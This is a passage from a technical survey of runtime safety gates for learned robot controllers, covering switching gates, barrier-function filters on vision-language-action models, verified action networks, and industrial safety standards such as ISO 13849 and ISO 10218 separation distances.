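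In one simulation, twelve robots on a circle drove to the opposite side at once. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times. Every robot arrived, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. For seven robots, checking a plan took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, even with random disturbances to the motion.

A second study simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another. The planner was a set of small neural networks for collision avoidance, designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and no decision module, two passed within 53 metres of each other. With the module, which was set to keep aircraft at least 457 metres apart, they stayed 488 metres apart. In a test with fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation exceeded the requirement by only 15 centimetres. The simulation left out wind and measurement error, so such a small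 margin would mean little in real flight.

Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could look ahead only about seven seconds in the two seconds between decisions. Aircraft that started 27 kilometres apart need a far longer look-ahead to pass one another. In this design, the aircraft stay safe if the computation runs out of time, but they would then follow stored escape plans instead of flying to their destinations.

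### Switching without need

Every safe gate will sometimes take over when the learned controller would have kept the robot safe. SOTER's drone took 10 seconds to fly a short test course under the fast, unverified controller alone, but it could collide with obstacles. It took 24 seconds under the fallback alone and 14 seconds with the gate switching between the two.

Checking a specific plan can reduce unnecessary intervention, because the gate no longer has to allow for the worst possible future commands. When Mehmood and colleagues flew four simulated aircraft across a circle, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept them at least 1,628 metres apart but forced large detours. With the decision module, the aircraft flew much straighter paths and still stayed a safe 488 metres apart.

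Such checks require a lot of computation for a small onboard computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) moves most of that computation to the design stage. The paper's wheeled robot, intended for tasks like delivering parcels along a pavement, drives at up to 1.5 metres a second and has to stay within a metre of its planned path. Whether the fallback controller can bring the robot back depends on its sideways error, its heading and the curvature of the path ahead. The region of states that are safe for every possible curvature is small, so a gate that uses it switches too early on gentle bends.

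Jäger and colleagues therefore divide the possible curvatures into narrow bins and compute a safe region $\mathcal{A}_k$ for each bin in advance. While the robot drives, the gate estimates which bins the path ahead will fall into and intersects only those regions:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{now}} = \bigcap_{k \in I} \mathcal{A}_k$$

where $I$ is the list of relevant bins. The fewer bins in $I$, the larger the region in which the learned controller may stay in charge. The gate also has several fallbacks with different settings, and it admits a command if any one of them could recover from the result. During a recovery, it may change to another fallback only if that one recovers faster, so it cannot alternate between them forever. The learned controller gets control back well inside a central region where the fallback is stable.

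The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Jäger and colleagues report that the gate kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and that it protected a controller trained by behaviour cloning on the real machine. The larger region introduces a new way to fail. If the gate estimates a gentle bend and the path turns sharply, the region is too large. One-step prediction was enough under the idealised equations but did not allow for a real robot's dynamics, so the researchers also used a detailed simulation to find how far ahead the gate must predict.

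A gate can make a robot perform worse without ever switching. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, put a Simplex-style monitor around LMDrive, a VLA that drives a simulated car. The monitor was meant to intervene when the car's direction conflicted with its navigation instruction near a junction. Separately, they rewrote the model's text input to link each instruction to the relevant hazards, such as a left turn to a pedestrian crossing the side road. The rewritten text alone raised the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, by 31 percent.

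The monitor detected no conflicts on the 16 test routes, but adding it to the model with the rewritten text still lowered the score. The monitor's software also clamped the model's control values when no alarm was active, which cut short the evasive manoeuvres that the rewritten text had prompted. Gates that correct commands change them deliberately, by a stated rule, but here the clamping was a side effect. Counting switches would not have revealed it. A better test is to record the commands on both sides of the gate and confirm that they are identical whenever the learned controller is active.

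### Flight experience

The best-known switching gate in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), guards against a human pilot's mistakes. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and climbed hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When only an immediate recovery would clear the ground, it takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. Pilots fly low on purpose, so the system waits until the last moment to keep needless switches rare. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

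According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the F3269 revision uses Auto-GCAS as a worked example in an appendix. The same switching rule would work with a neural network at the controls, since it depends on the aircraft's position and motion, not on what is flying it. Experience with Auto-GCAS is less informative about robots that work among people, because the system avoids terrain, which does not move and which the Air Force can map in advance.

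For learned controllers in flight, the fallback has usually been a person. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with a neural network in its control system and a human safety pilot ready to take over, and they call this the prevailing arrangement in flight tests of autonomous vehicles. The X-62A, a modified F-16, also had safety pilots aboard when machine-learning agents began to fly it in December 2022, and again in 2023 when the agents flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The US defence research agency DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the agents, but it means the dogfights did not test whether the safety pilots could take over when needed.

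## Gates that correct the command

A safety filter is a gate that makes the smallest change needed to make a command safe, and leaves the model in control. Suppose a command would move the gripper forwards and to the left, and only the forward motion would bring it too close to a glass. The filter slows the forward motion and leaves the leftward motion unchanged. A switching gate would discard the whole command and put the fallback in control, even if the gripper would have been only slightly too close.

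### The barrier condition

The filters that researchers have tested on VLAs mostly use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a gripper near a glass, $h$ can be the distance between them minus a margin. In its simplest form, the condition for admitting a command $u$ is

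$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha$ times its present value. With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, a gripper 10 centimetres from the boundary may approach it at up to 1 metre a second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 0.1 metres a second, and at the boundary the gripper may not approach at all.

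A robot that obeys this condition from a safe start keeps $h$ above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero, so the robot never leaves the safe set. If a push or a measurement error puts the gripper past the boundary, $h$ is negative and the condition requires the gripper to move back out. Earlier versions of the method required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, which would prevent the gripper from ever moving closer to the glass. Ames and colleagues call that stronger than necessary, and the $\alpha$ term removes the restriction.

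At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{model}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

$u^*$ is the model's command if that command meets the condition, and otherwise the nearest command that does. For example, a gripper 2 centimetres from the boundary may approach it at up to 0.2 metres a second. If the model's command is 0.4 towards the glass and 0.3 sideways, the filter outputs 0.2 and 0.3, and the gripper slides past the glass.

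If the model outputs a command of 0.4 straight at the glass and nothing sideways, the gripper slows to a stop in front of the glass and stays there for as long as the command continues. Control theorists call this resting point an undesired equilibrium. Work cited in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) also covers filters that make a system cycle endlessly. The robot is safe in both cases but doesn't finish its task.

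### Braking too late

The condition above assumes the filter can set the arm's speed instantly. Real motors need time to brake, so the choice of $h$ and $\alpha$ matters a great deal.

For example, an arm might move towards a boundary at 1.0 metre per second and be able to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If $h$ is the distance $d$ to the boundary, the filter limits the speed $v$ to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, the filter first acts when $d$ is 0.10 metres. Stopping takes $v^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$ metres, so the arm overshoots the boundary by 0.15 metres, even though the filter solved every optimisation correctly.

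To follow the limit $v = \alpha d$ exactly, the arm has to decelerate at $\alpha v$. That is 10 metres per second squared at the start, five times what the motors can deliver. Lowering $\alpha$ to 2 reduces this to 2 metres per second squared, and the arm no longer overshoots. But the filter now starts slowing the arm half a metre away, twice the distance it needs to stop, and the arm creeps through the last few centimetres.

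A better repair is to include the braking distance in the barrier:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is the available deceleration. The filter now chooses an acceleration instead of a speed. Full braking holds this $h$ constant, so an admissible command exists from every state in which $h$ is not negative. With $\alpha$ at 10 again, the filter first acts when $h$ is 0.10 metres, which at full speed means 0.35 metres from the boundary.

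| Barrier | Filter first acts at | Speed 10 cm from the boundary | Time from 50 cm to 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.10 m | 1.0 m/s | overshoots by 0.15 m |
| Distance only, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.50 m | 0.20 m/s | 2.0 s |
| Distance and braking, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.35 m | 0.62 m/s | 0.7 s |

The barrier with braking is almost three times as fast as the cautious one, but it relies on a speed measurement and the value used for $a$. If a heavy object in the gripper halves the deceleration, the arm overshoots again. The filter also requires a robot interface that accepts accelerations or torques, whereas most VLAs output positions or velocities.

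### Reachability and prediction

A reachability-based filter does not need an engineer to guess a good $h$. Before the robot runs, software computes for every state the best that any controller could do from there:

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ h(x(t))$$

If $V$ is negative, no sequence of commands can prevent a violation. The filter passes the model's commands until $V$ is nearly zero, then applies the command that achieves the maximum. Starting from distance alone, this calculation finds the braking distance, but it can be very large. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with 100 values for each would have $10^{28}$ points. Researchers have therefore trained networks to approximate $V$, but Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) object in *VLPSA* that safety then depends on how accurate the learned models are.

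At each step while the robot runs, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the model's command, keeps the robot safe over a short horizon and ends with the robot in a region where a backup controller can hold it. The filter can adjust this plan until it is acceptable, whereas the black-box Simplex gate only accepts or rejects the plan it is given. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026) combines prediction with a barrier by applying the barrier condition to the lowest value of $h$ along the predicted path and requiring the path to end in a backup safe set. Prediction requires more computation at every step and is only as good as the model of the robot and its surroundings.

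### Four filters on the same robot model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present AEGIS in *VLSA* as the first barrier filter on a VLA. Before the arm moves, AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. It then locates the object with depth cameras and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and $h$ is the distance between the two. The filter's optimization program has a single constraint and takes about 0.36 milliseconds to solve.

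To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes in which an obstacle stands near the target object or in the arm's path. Over 1,600 episodes, π0.5 alone hit something in 82.9 percent and completed the task in 57.8 percent. Adding AEGIS reduced collisions to 31.1 percent of episodes. It also raised task success to 67.5 percent, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over objects that then hid the target. In the suite with the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

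AEGIS uses distance alone and an $\alpha$ of 10, the combination that overshoots in the example above. Hu and colleagues model the gripper's speed as 0.2 times the command, so commands of up to 1 move it at no more than 0.2 metres per second along each axis. At that speed the filter requires only 2 metres per second squared of braking, which the arm in the example could deliver. The same setting would cause overshoot on a faster robot.

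Agarwal's multi-link shield extends AEGIS to more of the arm and to moving obstacles. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds a constraint to the same program. The shield measures the obstacle's shape once, then tracks its position in the camera image. Across six test conditions, one with a stationary obstacle and five with obstacles moving at 5 centimetres a second, the collision rate fell from 65.62 to 27.27 percent. Safe success, meaning completing the task without a collision, rose from 29.35 to 50.43 percent. When Agarwal counted only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle, the collision rate fell from 53.85 to 13.17 percent.

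AEGIS had a collision rate of 35.74 percent in the same tests, significantly higher than the shield's, but their rates of safe success did not differ significantly. In a fairer test of the extra ellipsoids, with everything else kept the same, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut collisions in static scenes from 31.31 to 25.19 percent. Agarwal also ran 16 episodes with the shield and 16 without it on a small physical arm, the SO-101. The arm touched the hazard in 3 episodes with the shield and 11 without it, and completed the task in 11 with the shield and 13 without it.

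A filter also has to exempt the object the robot is meant to approach, which can change within seconds from a cup it must pick up to a tray. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, identify that object using π0.5 itself. A transformer network contains many attention heads, which weigh how much each part of the input matters to another part. They found one head that mostly attends to the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter exempts that object and treats all others as obstacles, updating their positions 20 times a second. When obstacles moved during the episode, the collision rate averaged 27 percent, compared with 71 percent for a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. In static scenes, their filter had a higher collision rate than the fixed one, 27 percent against 21.

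This design gives up part of the gate's independence. If π0.5 mistakes the wine glass for the cup, its attention may well be on the glass, and the filter would then stop protecting the glass just as the arm reaches for it. In the paper's 80 episodes of long tasks, low attention to the correct object early on was a good predictor of failure, which suggests that the signal is weakest when the filter is most needed. The filter treats everything as an obstacle when no object clearly stands out, but this doesn't help if the model's attention is firmly on the wrong object.

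VLPSA, the filter from Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. It divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks those that contain an obstacle, and solves Poisson's equation over the free ones. The solution is zero at every obstacle surface and positive elsewhere, so it can serve as $h$ for a cluttered table without fitting ellipsoids. The filter applies a separate constraint to each of hundreds of points on the arm's surface. Processing a grid of 1-centimetre cells over the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds, so the researchers use fine cells near the task and coarse ones elsewhere, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

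In simulation, VLPSA reduced the collision rate from 76.9 to 8.8 percent, while AEGIS had a rate of 27.0 percent under the same rules. Without constraints for the held object, VLPSA's rate was 23.3 percent, so most of its advantage over AEGIS in these scenes came from protecting what the gripper carries. VLPSA finished fewer tasks, so its safe success rate was 52.1 percent, about the same as AEGIS's 54.4 percent.

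| Filter | Protects | Test | Collisions, π0.5 alone and filtered | Safe success, alone and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Gripper | Static | 82.9% → 31.1% | not given |
| Multi-link shield (Agarwal) | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Attention-guided (Park, Zhang and colleagues) | Gripper | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
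| VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Whole arm and held object | Static, revised rules | 76.9% → 8.8% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

The rows of this table are not a ranking because the test conditions differ. The two tests with moving obstacles use different paths. Wilkinson and colleagues changed how the benchmark counts collisions and successes, gave every filter the obstacle's identity, and ran the controllers at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz. For comparison, Park, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed filter that imitates AEGIS, not AEGIS itself.

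The measured collision rate of AEGIS varies from paper to paper. In static scenes it was 31.1 percent in its developers' tests, 30.8 in Agarwal's, 27.0 in those of Wilkinson and colleagues, and 35.3 in Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. A gap of eight points between two filters tested in different papers may therefore be due to the test set-ups rather than the filters.

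Different time limits can also distort comparisons. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies safety constraints while the model is still generating its commands. In the eight scenes of one suite, this method avoided collisions in 84 percent of episodes, compared with 75 percent for AEGIS. But in one scene its episodes averaged 484 steps, while the AEGIS runs had to end after 300 steps.

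### From theorem to robot

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle, provided that the filter has identified the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In their tests, almost a third of episodes still had a collision, which they attribute to errors in the perceived obstacle and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard.

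Perception errors can't explain all the collisions, because 14.4 percent of episodes in static scenes still had one when Agarwal gave the multi-link shield the exact shape and position of the obstacle. An unguarded object in the gripper may account for some of these, given how much VLPSA improved by protecting it. Agarwal lists several other ways the running system departs from the theorem.

The filter controls the gripper and can only estimate how the forearm will follow. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while the gripper stays still, so the forearm may not move as the constraint assumes. The theorem also requires continuous correction, but the robot holds each command for 50 milliseconds. During a step of length $\Delta t$, a gripper moving at its speed limit covers $\alpha h\,\Delta t$, where $h$ is the remaining distance. At 20 Hz with $\alpha$ at 10, that is half the remaining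 distance, which is safe if the arm follows its commands. At 5 Hz it would be twice the remaining distance.

The obstacle's own speed is missing from the constraint as well. Imagine an obstacle moving towards a stationary arm at speed $w$. The filter does nothing until $h$ is negative, and then makes the arm retreat at $-\alpha h$. The retreat matches the obstacle's speed only when

$$h = -\frac{w}{\alpha}$$

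An obstacle moving at the benchmark's 5 centimetres a second gets 5 millimetres past the boundary, which a modest margin can absorb. A hand moving at 1 metre a second would get 10 centimetres past it. Lowering $\alpha$ to 2, which fixed the braking problem, would increase that distance to 50 centimetres. Including the obstacle's speed in $\dot h$, as the VLPSA constraint does, corrects this, although a fast enough obstacle can still require the arm to move faster than its joints allow.

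In that case the optimisation has no solution. Conflicting constraints can have the same result even at low speed. If a bottle slides into the space between the gripper and the forearm, the gripper's constraint might require the arm to move right at 0.2 metres a second or more while the forearm's allows at most 0.1, so no command satisfies both.

The multi-link shield then fails open, letting the model's original command through even though an obstacle is already too close for any permitted movement. Agarwal therefore claims no guarantee for the deployed system and presents the drop in collisions as an empirical result. The attention-guided filter instead commands zero movement, which is the better default for an arm on a table, but a stationary arm cannot avoid a moving obstacle.

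Engineers can also let the program violate its constraints by the smallest possible amount, so that it always returns a command. This keeps the arm moving in roughly the right direction, but the command is no longer safe by the filter's definition. A separately assured fallback controller is the more complete solution, but none of the four filters has one. A filter with a fallback would combine both kinds of gate, correcting commands where it can and switching to the fallback where it can't. Engineers would then have to show that the fallback works from every state in which the optimisation might fail, which is the same recoverable region that a switching gate needs.

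### Lost task success

The nearest safe command is the one closest in velocity to the original, and that closeness has little to do with whether the robot can still finish its task. Hu and colleagues observed AEGIS pushing the arm to heights that are rare in π0.5's training data, where the model behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. In Agarwal's static scenes, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent when the multi-link filter was active. Part of this rise occurred because more episodes were collision-free, but even among those episodes, the share left unfinished rose from 9 to 29 percent.

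Action chunks make recovery harder because the model can't react to a correction until its next call. A filter can also magnify small defects in the model. With the largest obstacle movement, Agarwal's changes to speed up π0.5 had no significant effect on task success without the shield, but lowered it by 4.2 percentage points with it.

VLPSA reduced task completion most in the suite that varies the target object, from 49.5 percent with π0.5 alone to 39.0 percent with the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues saw that after the filter pushed the arm off its path, the model tried to pick up objects that the filter blocked it from touching. Safe success in that suite still rose from 20.8 to 38.2 percent, so most of the successes the filter removed had involved a collision.

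Park, Hong and colleagues use the model's action chunk to predict the gripper's path. If an obstacle blocks it, the software plans a detour with three waypoints, the last of which rejoins the path. The filter then gives priority to commands that lead towards the next waypoint, but every command must still satisfy the barrier condition. Safe success rose from 47.2 percent with AEGIS to 49.7 percent with their method. They ran ten episodes per scene, 320 in all, so the gain is eight episodes, and safe success fell in one of the four suites. The idea is sensible, but the experiment is too small to show that it works.

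Training the model with the filter in place might prevent the problem, because the model would learn what happens after a correction and how to continue from there. Hu and colleagues recommend adding such situations to the training data, and Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections back to the model.

Care is needed with what the training rewards. When the filter limits the approach speed to 0.2 metres a second, requests for 0.4 and 0.8 both move the arm at 0.2 and earn the same reward. The model therefore has no reason to request less, and may come to depend on the filter, like the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained behind a switching gate. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction,

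$$\lambda\,\|u^* - u_{\text{model}}\|^2$$

restores the incentive. With the weight $\lambda$ at 1, it charges 0.04 for the request of 0.4 and 0.36 for the request of 0.8. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the model may learn to stay far away from every obstacle, including the ones next to its target.

### Verifying the part that outputs the action

Nobody can verify a whole VLA, so the FEARL design in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the learned controller into a large network and a small one that can be verified. The large network processes the images and the instruction, and summarises them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines this summary with readings from dedicated safety sensors and chooses the final action.

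Verification software then checks the small network before the robot runs. For an indoor robot with 11 laser distance readings, a rule might be that the small network must not choose "forward" when the readings ahead are short. The rule has to hold for every possible summary, so it holds even when the large network's summary is wrong. Developers could therefore retrain the large network and keep the certificate, as long as they don't change the small one.

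The software certified 78.9 percent of the small network's input space for the indoor robot, in about 25 minutes, and 82.7 percent for a four-legged outdoor robot. In the remaining space, a conventional shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. The certificate is statistical, with 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume is unsafe. A robot that spends much of its time in that unsafe part would be in danger far more than 0.5 percent of the time.

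Between 1.3 and 2.7 percent of navigation episodes violated a rule without the shield, and none did with it. Task success fell by about two percentage points for two of the three navigation controllers. For the third, which used a small VLA as its large network, success fell from 80.1 to 68.2 percent, although the shield replaced only 1.13 percent of actions. Evidently, a few badly timed corrections can spoil a task even when most of the input space is certified.

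Corsi and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot in a real room. Over 18 episodes with the shield on, it reached its goal 61.1 percent of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8 percent of episodes. This is encouraging, but 18 episodes is a small sample. A robot that collides in 15 percent of episodes would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision.

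FEARL still needs a shield outside the certified region, because the small network is part of the learned controller and can make errors there. Where the certificate applies, the robot executes the learned action unchanged, so no correction pushes it into situations it has not learned to handle. But the robots in these experiments choose among only three or four actions, such as turning left or driving forward, whereas an arm moves continuously in seven joints. The rules must also refer to things the safety sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of keeping a glass cup away from the edge of a table, which no rule about laser distances can express.

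## Safety-rated stops, speed limits and separation distances

For decades, factories have protected people from robot arms with gates much simpler than a safety filter. These gates measure a few quantities, such as joint speed or the distance to the nearest person, and when one crosses a limit, they stop the robot instead of correcting its commands. Engineers call this protection a safety function. It must work with a stated reliability, and outside assessors can certify it. The research filters that correct π0.5's commands have no such rating.

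The safety logic usually runs on a safety controller, an industrial computer separate from the one that runs the learned controller. The safety controller has its own connection to the motor drives, and its program is short enough for people to review completely.

### Limits beneath the software

The simplest of these functions is safe torque-off. A circuit in the motor drive blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors, and the motor can't produce torque without those signals. The circuit is below every layer of software, so no command can bypass it. In *WB-WAM*, for example, finger commands skip the learned tracking policy, but safe torque-off would still stop the finger motors from producing torque if their drives had it.

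Without motor torque, a moving joint can coast and a raised arm sinks under its own weight. Many arms therefore have brakes that springs press shut and an electric current holds open, so losing power also closes them.

With a monitored speed limit, the safety controller reads joint speeds from position sensors and triggers a stop if they are too high. A monitored limit of 0.25 metres a second stops the arm if it exceeds that speed, whereas a cap of 0.25 slows the arm to that speed. Engineers can use both, setting a cap of 0.22 metres a second in ordinary software so that the monitor acts only if the cap fails. A monitored position limit works the same way for a joint angle or a region of space, such as everything beyond the edge of a table. It has to trigger before the arm reaches the edge, because the arm needs some distance to stop.

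A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot unless another device keeps resetting it. It detects a crashed computer, but not one that keeps running and outputs bad commands.

Stop signals used to need their own wires, but safety protocols now send them over the same network as ordinary data. Agility Robotics built one such protocol, Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE), into its humanoid Digit, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Each message carries a sequence number, an address and a checksum, so the receiver can detect lost, repeated, misdirected or damaged messages. If no valid message arrives in time, the receiver puts the machine into a preset condition, usually with the power off, so cutting the cable has the same effect as pressing the stop button.

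### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | On an arm | On a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes close; the arm may leave its path while it slows down | Falls |
| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | Slows down along its path, then the brakes hold it | Can sit or squat before the power goes off |
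| 2 | Stays on after the robot has stopped | Holds still under power and can resume quickly | Can stay standing |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts. In a category 1 stop, a controller still drives the motors while the robot slows down, and that controller may be what failed. The safety controller therefore monitors the slowdown or runs a timer, and cuts the power if the robot takes too long. After a category 2 stop, the safety controller has to keep checking that the powered joints are not moving.

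### Performance levels and dual channels

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, which means not working when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
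| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

Level d, a common target for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor drive, so an excellent safety controller cannot make up for a poor scanner. It does not cover whether the speed limit is correct, so if somebody enters 2.5 metres a second instead of 0.25, a level d speed monitor will allow speeds up to 2.5.

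The standard also sorts designs into categories B and 1 to 4, which are unrelated to the stop categories. In a Category 3 design, no single fault may disable the safety function, and wherever practicable the system must detect the fault by the next time the function is needed. Engineers usually achieve this with two channels. For example, the current to the motors can pass through two relays in series, so that opening either one cuts the power. If the contacts of one relay weld shut, the other can still open. The safety controller compares the two relays after each stop, detects the welded one and prevents the robot from restarting. Without this comparison, the robot would keep running normally with one good relay until that one welded too.

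Two channels are much less help against common-cause failure, so ISO 13849 also requires separate measures against that.

### How far away the robot must stay

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) notes that its 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a space with people. The standard offers two main methods for such robots. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or press. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone.

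The second method requires a protective separation distance. In the form that ISO/TS 15066 introduced, with its three allowances combined into one, it is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + A$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ the time until the robot starts to brake, $T_s$ the time it then takes to stop, and $B$ the distance it covers while braking. The allowance $A$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, as well as a hand that reaches ahead of the detected body. The robot's terms are the same as for the delivery robot behind the cart, but here the person also keeps walking until the robot has stopped.

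As an illustration, let the person walk at 1.6 metres a second and the robot move at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops 0.3 seconds later, after another 0.15 metres, and the allowances come to 0.32 metres. Then

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 1.21 \text{ metres}$$

The person's walking accounts for more than half of this distance. If the reaction takes 0.3 seconds instead, the distance grows to 1.73 metres. Every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres, and the reaction time has to include the camera's exposure, the computation, the network and any watchdog timer that must run out first. These values are made up. The designer of a real workplace has to measure the stopping time with the heaviest load and take the terms and defaults from the current edition of the standard.

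Engineers can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the robot may move at a given distance $d$. With a constant deceleration $a$ and a minimum distance $C$, Parma and colleagues give the usual rule as

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

The settings are a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a minimum distance of 0.25 metres. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the arm may move at up to 1.41 metres per second when they are 2 metres away and 0.56 metres per second when they are 1 metre away, and it must be stationary when they are 0.49 metres away.

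### Building the distance into a filter

This rule treats everyone as if they were walking straight at the robot. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm moving objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, near a person whose movements came from a recording. Under the usual rule, the arm averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps.

Their filter uses the person's measured speed and acceleration instead. It predicts how close the robot would come to the person if it made a worst-case stop now, and uses this distance minus 0.25 metres as the barrier function $h$. In one version, the filter could push the arm off its path freely. The arm completed 994 laps but reached only 63 percent of its waypoints, and its evasive movements intruded into the operator's workspace. The other version slows the arm first and confines it to a narrow tube around its path. With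 this version, the arm completed 789 laps and reached 93 percent of its waypoints. If the filter finds no acceptable command in this version, it brakes the arm as hard as it can.

The method allows the extra speed because it relies on measurements. If a person is standing still 1 metre away, putting their measured speed of zero into the formula above raises the arm's limit from 0.56 to 1.60 metres a second. If the person then lunges forward, the arm has to slow down in time. In tests on a real arm that hung from the ceiling, $h$ was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the motors could not reverse it fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest using a larger minimum distance to address this. They also conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but this is true only for people whose movements stay close to the prediction.

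The filter ran in Python on a desktop processor. It missed its deadline in 0.0004 percent of control cycles, or about seven times an hour, and each time it repeated the previous command. Repeating a command for 2 milliseconds is harmless, but a factory would still need a certified monitor behind a filter like this. If that monitor uses a fixed approach speed of 1.6 metres a second for everyone, it will slow the arm down again and most of the gain will disappear. Engineers could keep the gain only by also certifying the measurement of the person's movement. Parma and colleagues report that sensors with certified tracking of people have begun to reach the market.

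### Two low-cost computers

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built from two inexpensive computer boards and aimed at Category 3 and performance level d. Each board has its own memory, power supply and watchdog, and runs a neural network that finds people in camera images. If one board detects a fault in the other, it can keep protecting people while the faulty board restarts. The robot makes a category 1 stop when someone is in the inner zone and slows down when someone is in the next zone.

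The delay from camera to safety decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 58. Huang and colleagues call 58 milliseconds the worst case, but they measured only 10,000 cycles, or roughly six minutes of operation, far less than the million hours on which level d is based.

They also injected four faults. A board detected a hung neural processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38 and the loss of its partner's regular status signal in 52. A sensor fault took 2 seconds to detect because they had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. In that time, a person can walk 3.2 metres with only the other board to protect them. The two boards have the same design, so if one network misses a person, the other probably will too.

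Huang and colleagues used a language model at the design stage to turn the text of ISO 13849 into a distance rule, which then runs as ordinary code. The rule multiplies the combined speed of person and robot by the delay, then adds a constant for braking, for which they suggest 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. With the illustrative values above, this gives

$$2.6 \times 0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.15 = 0.485 \text{ metres}$$

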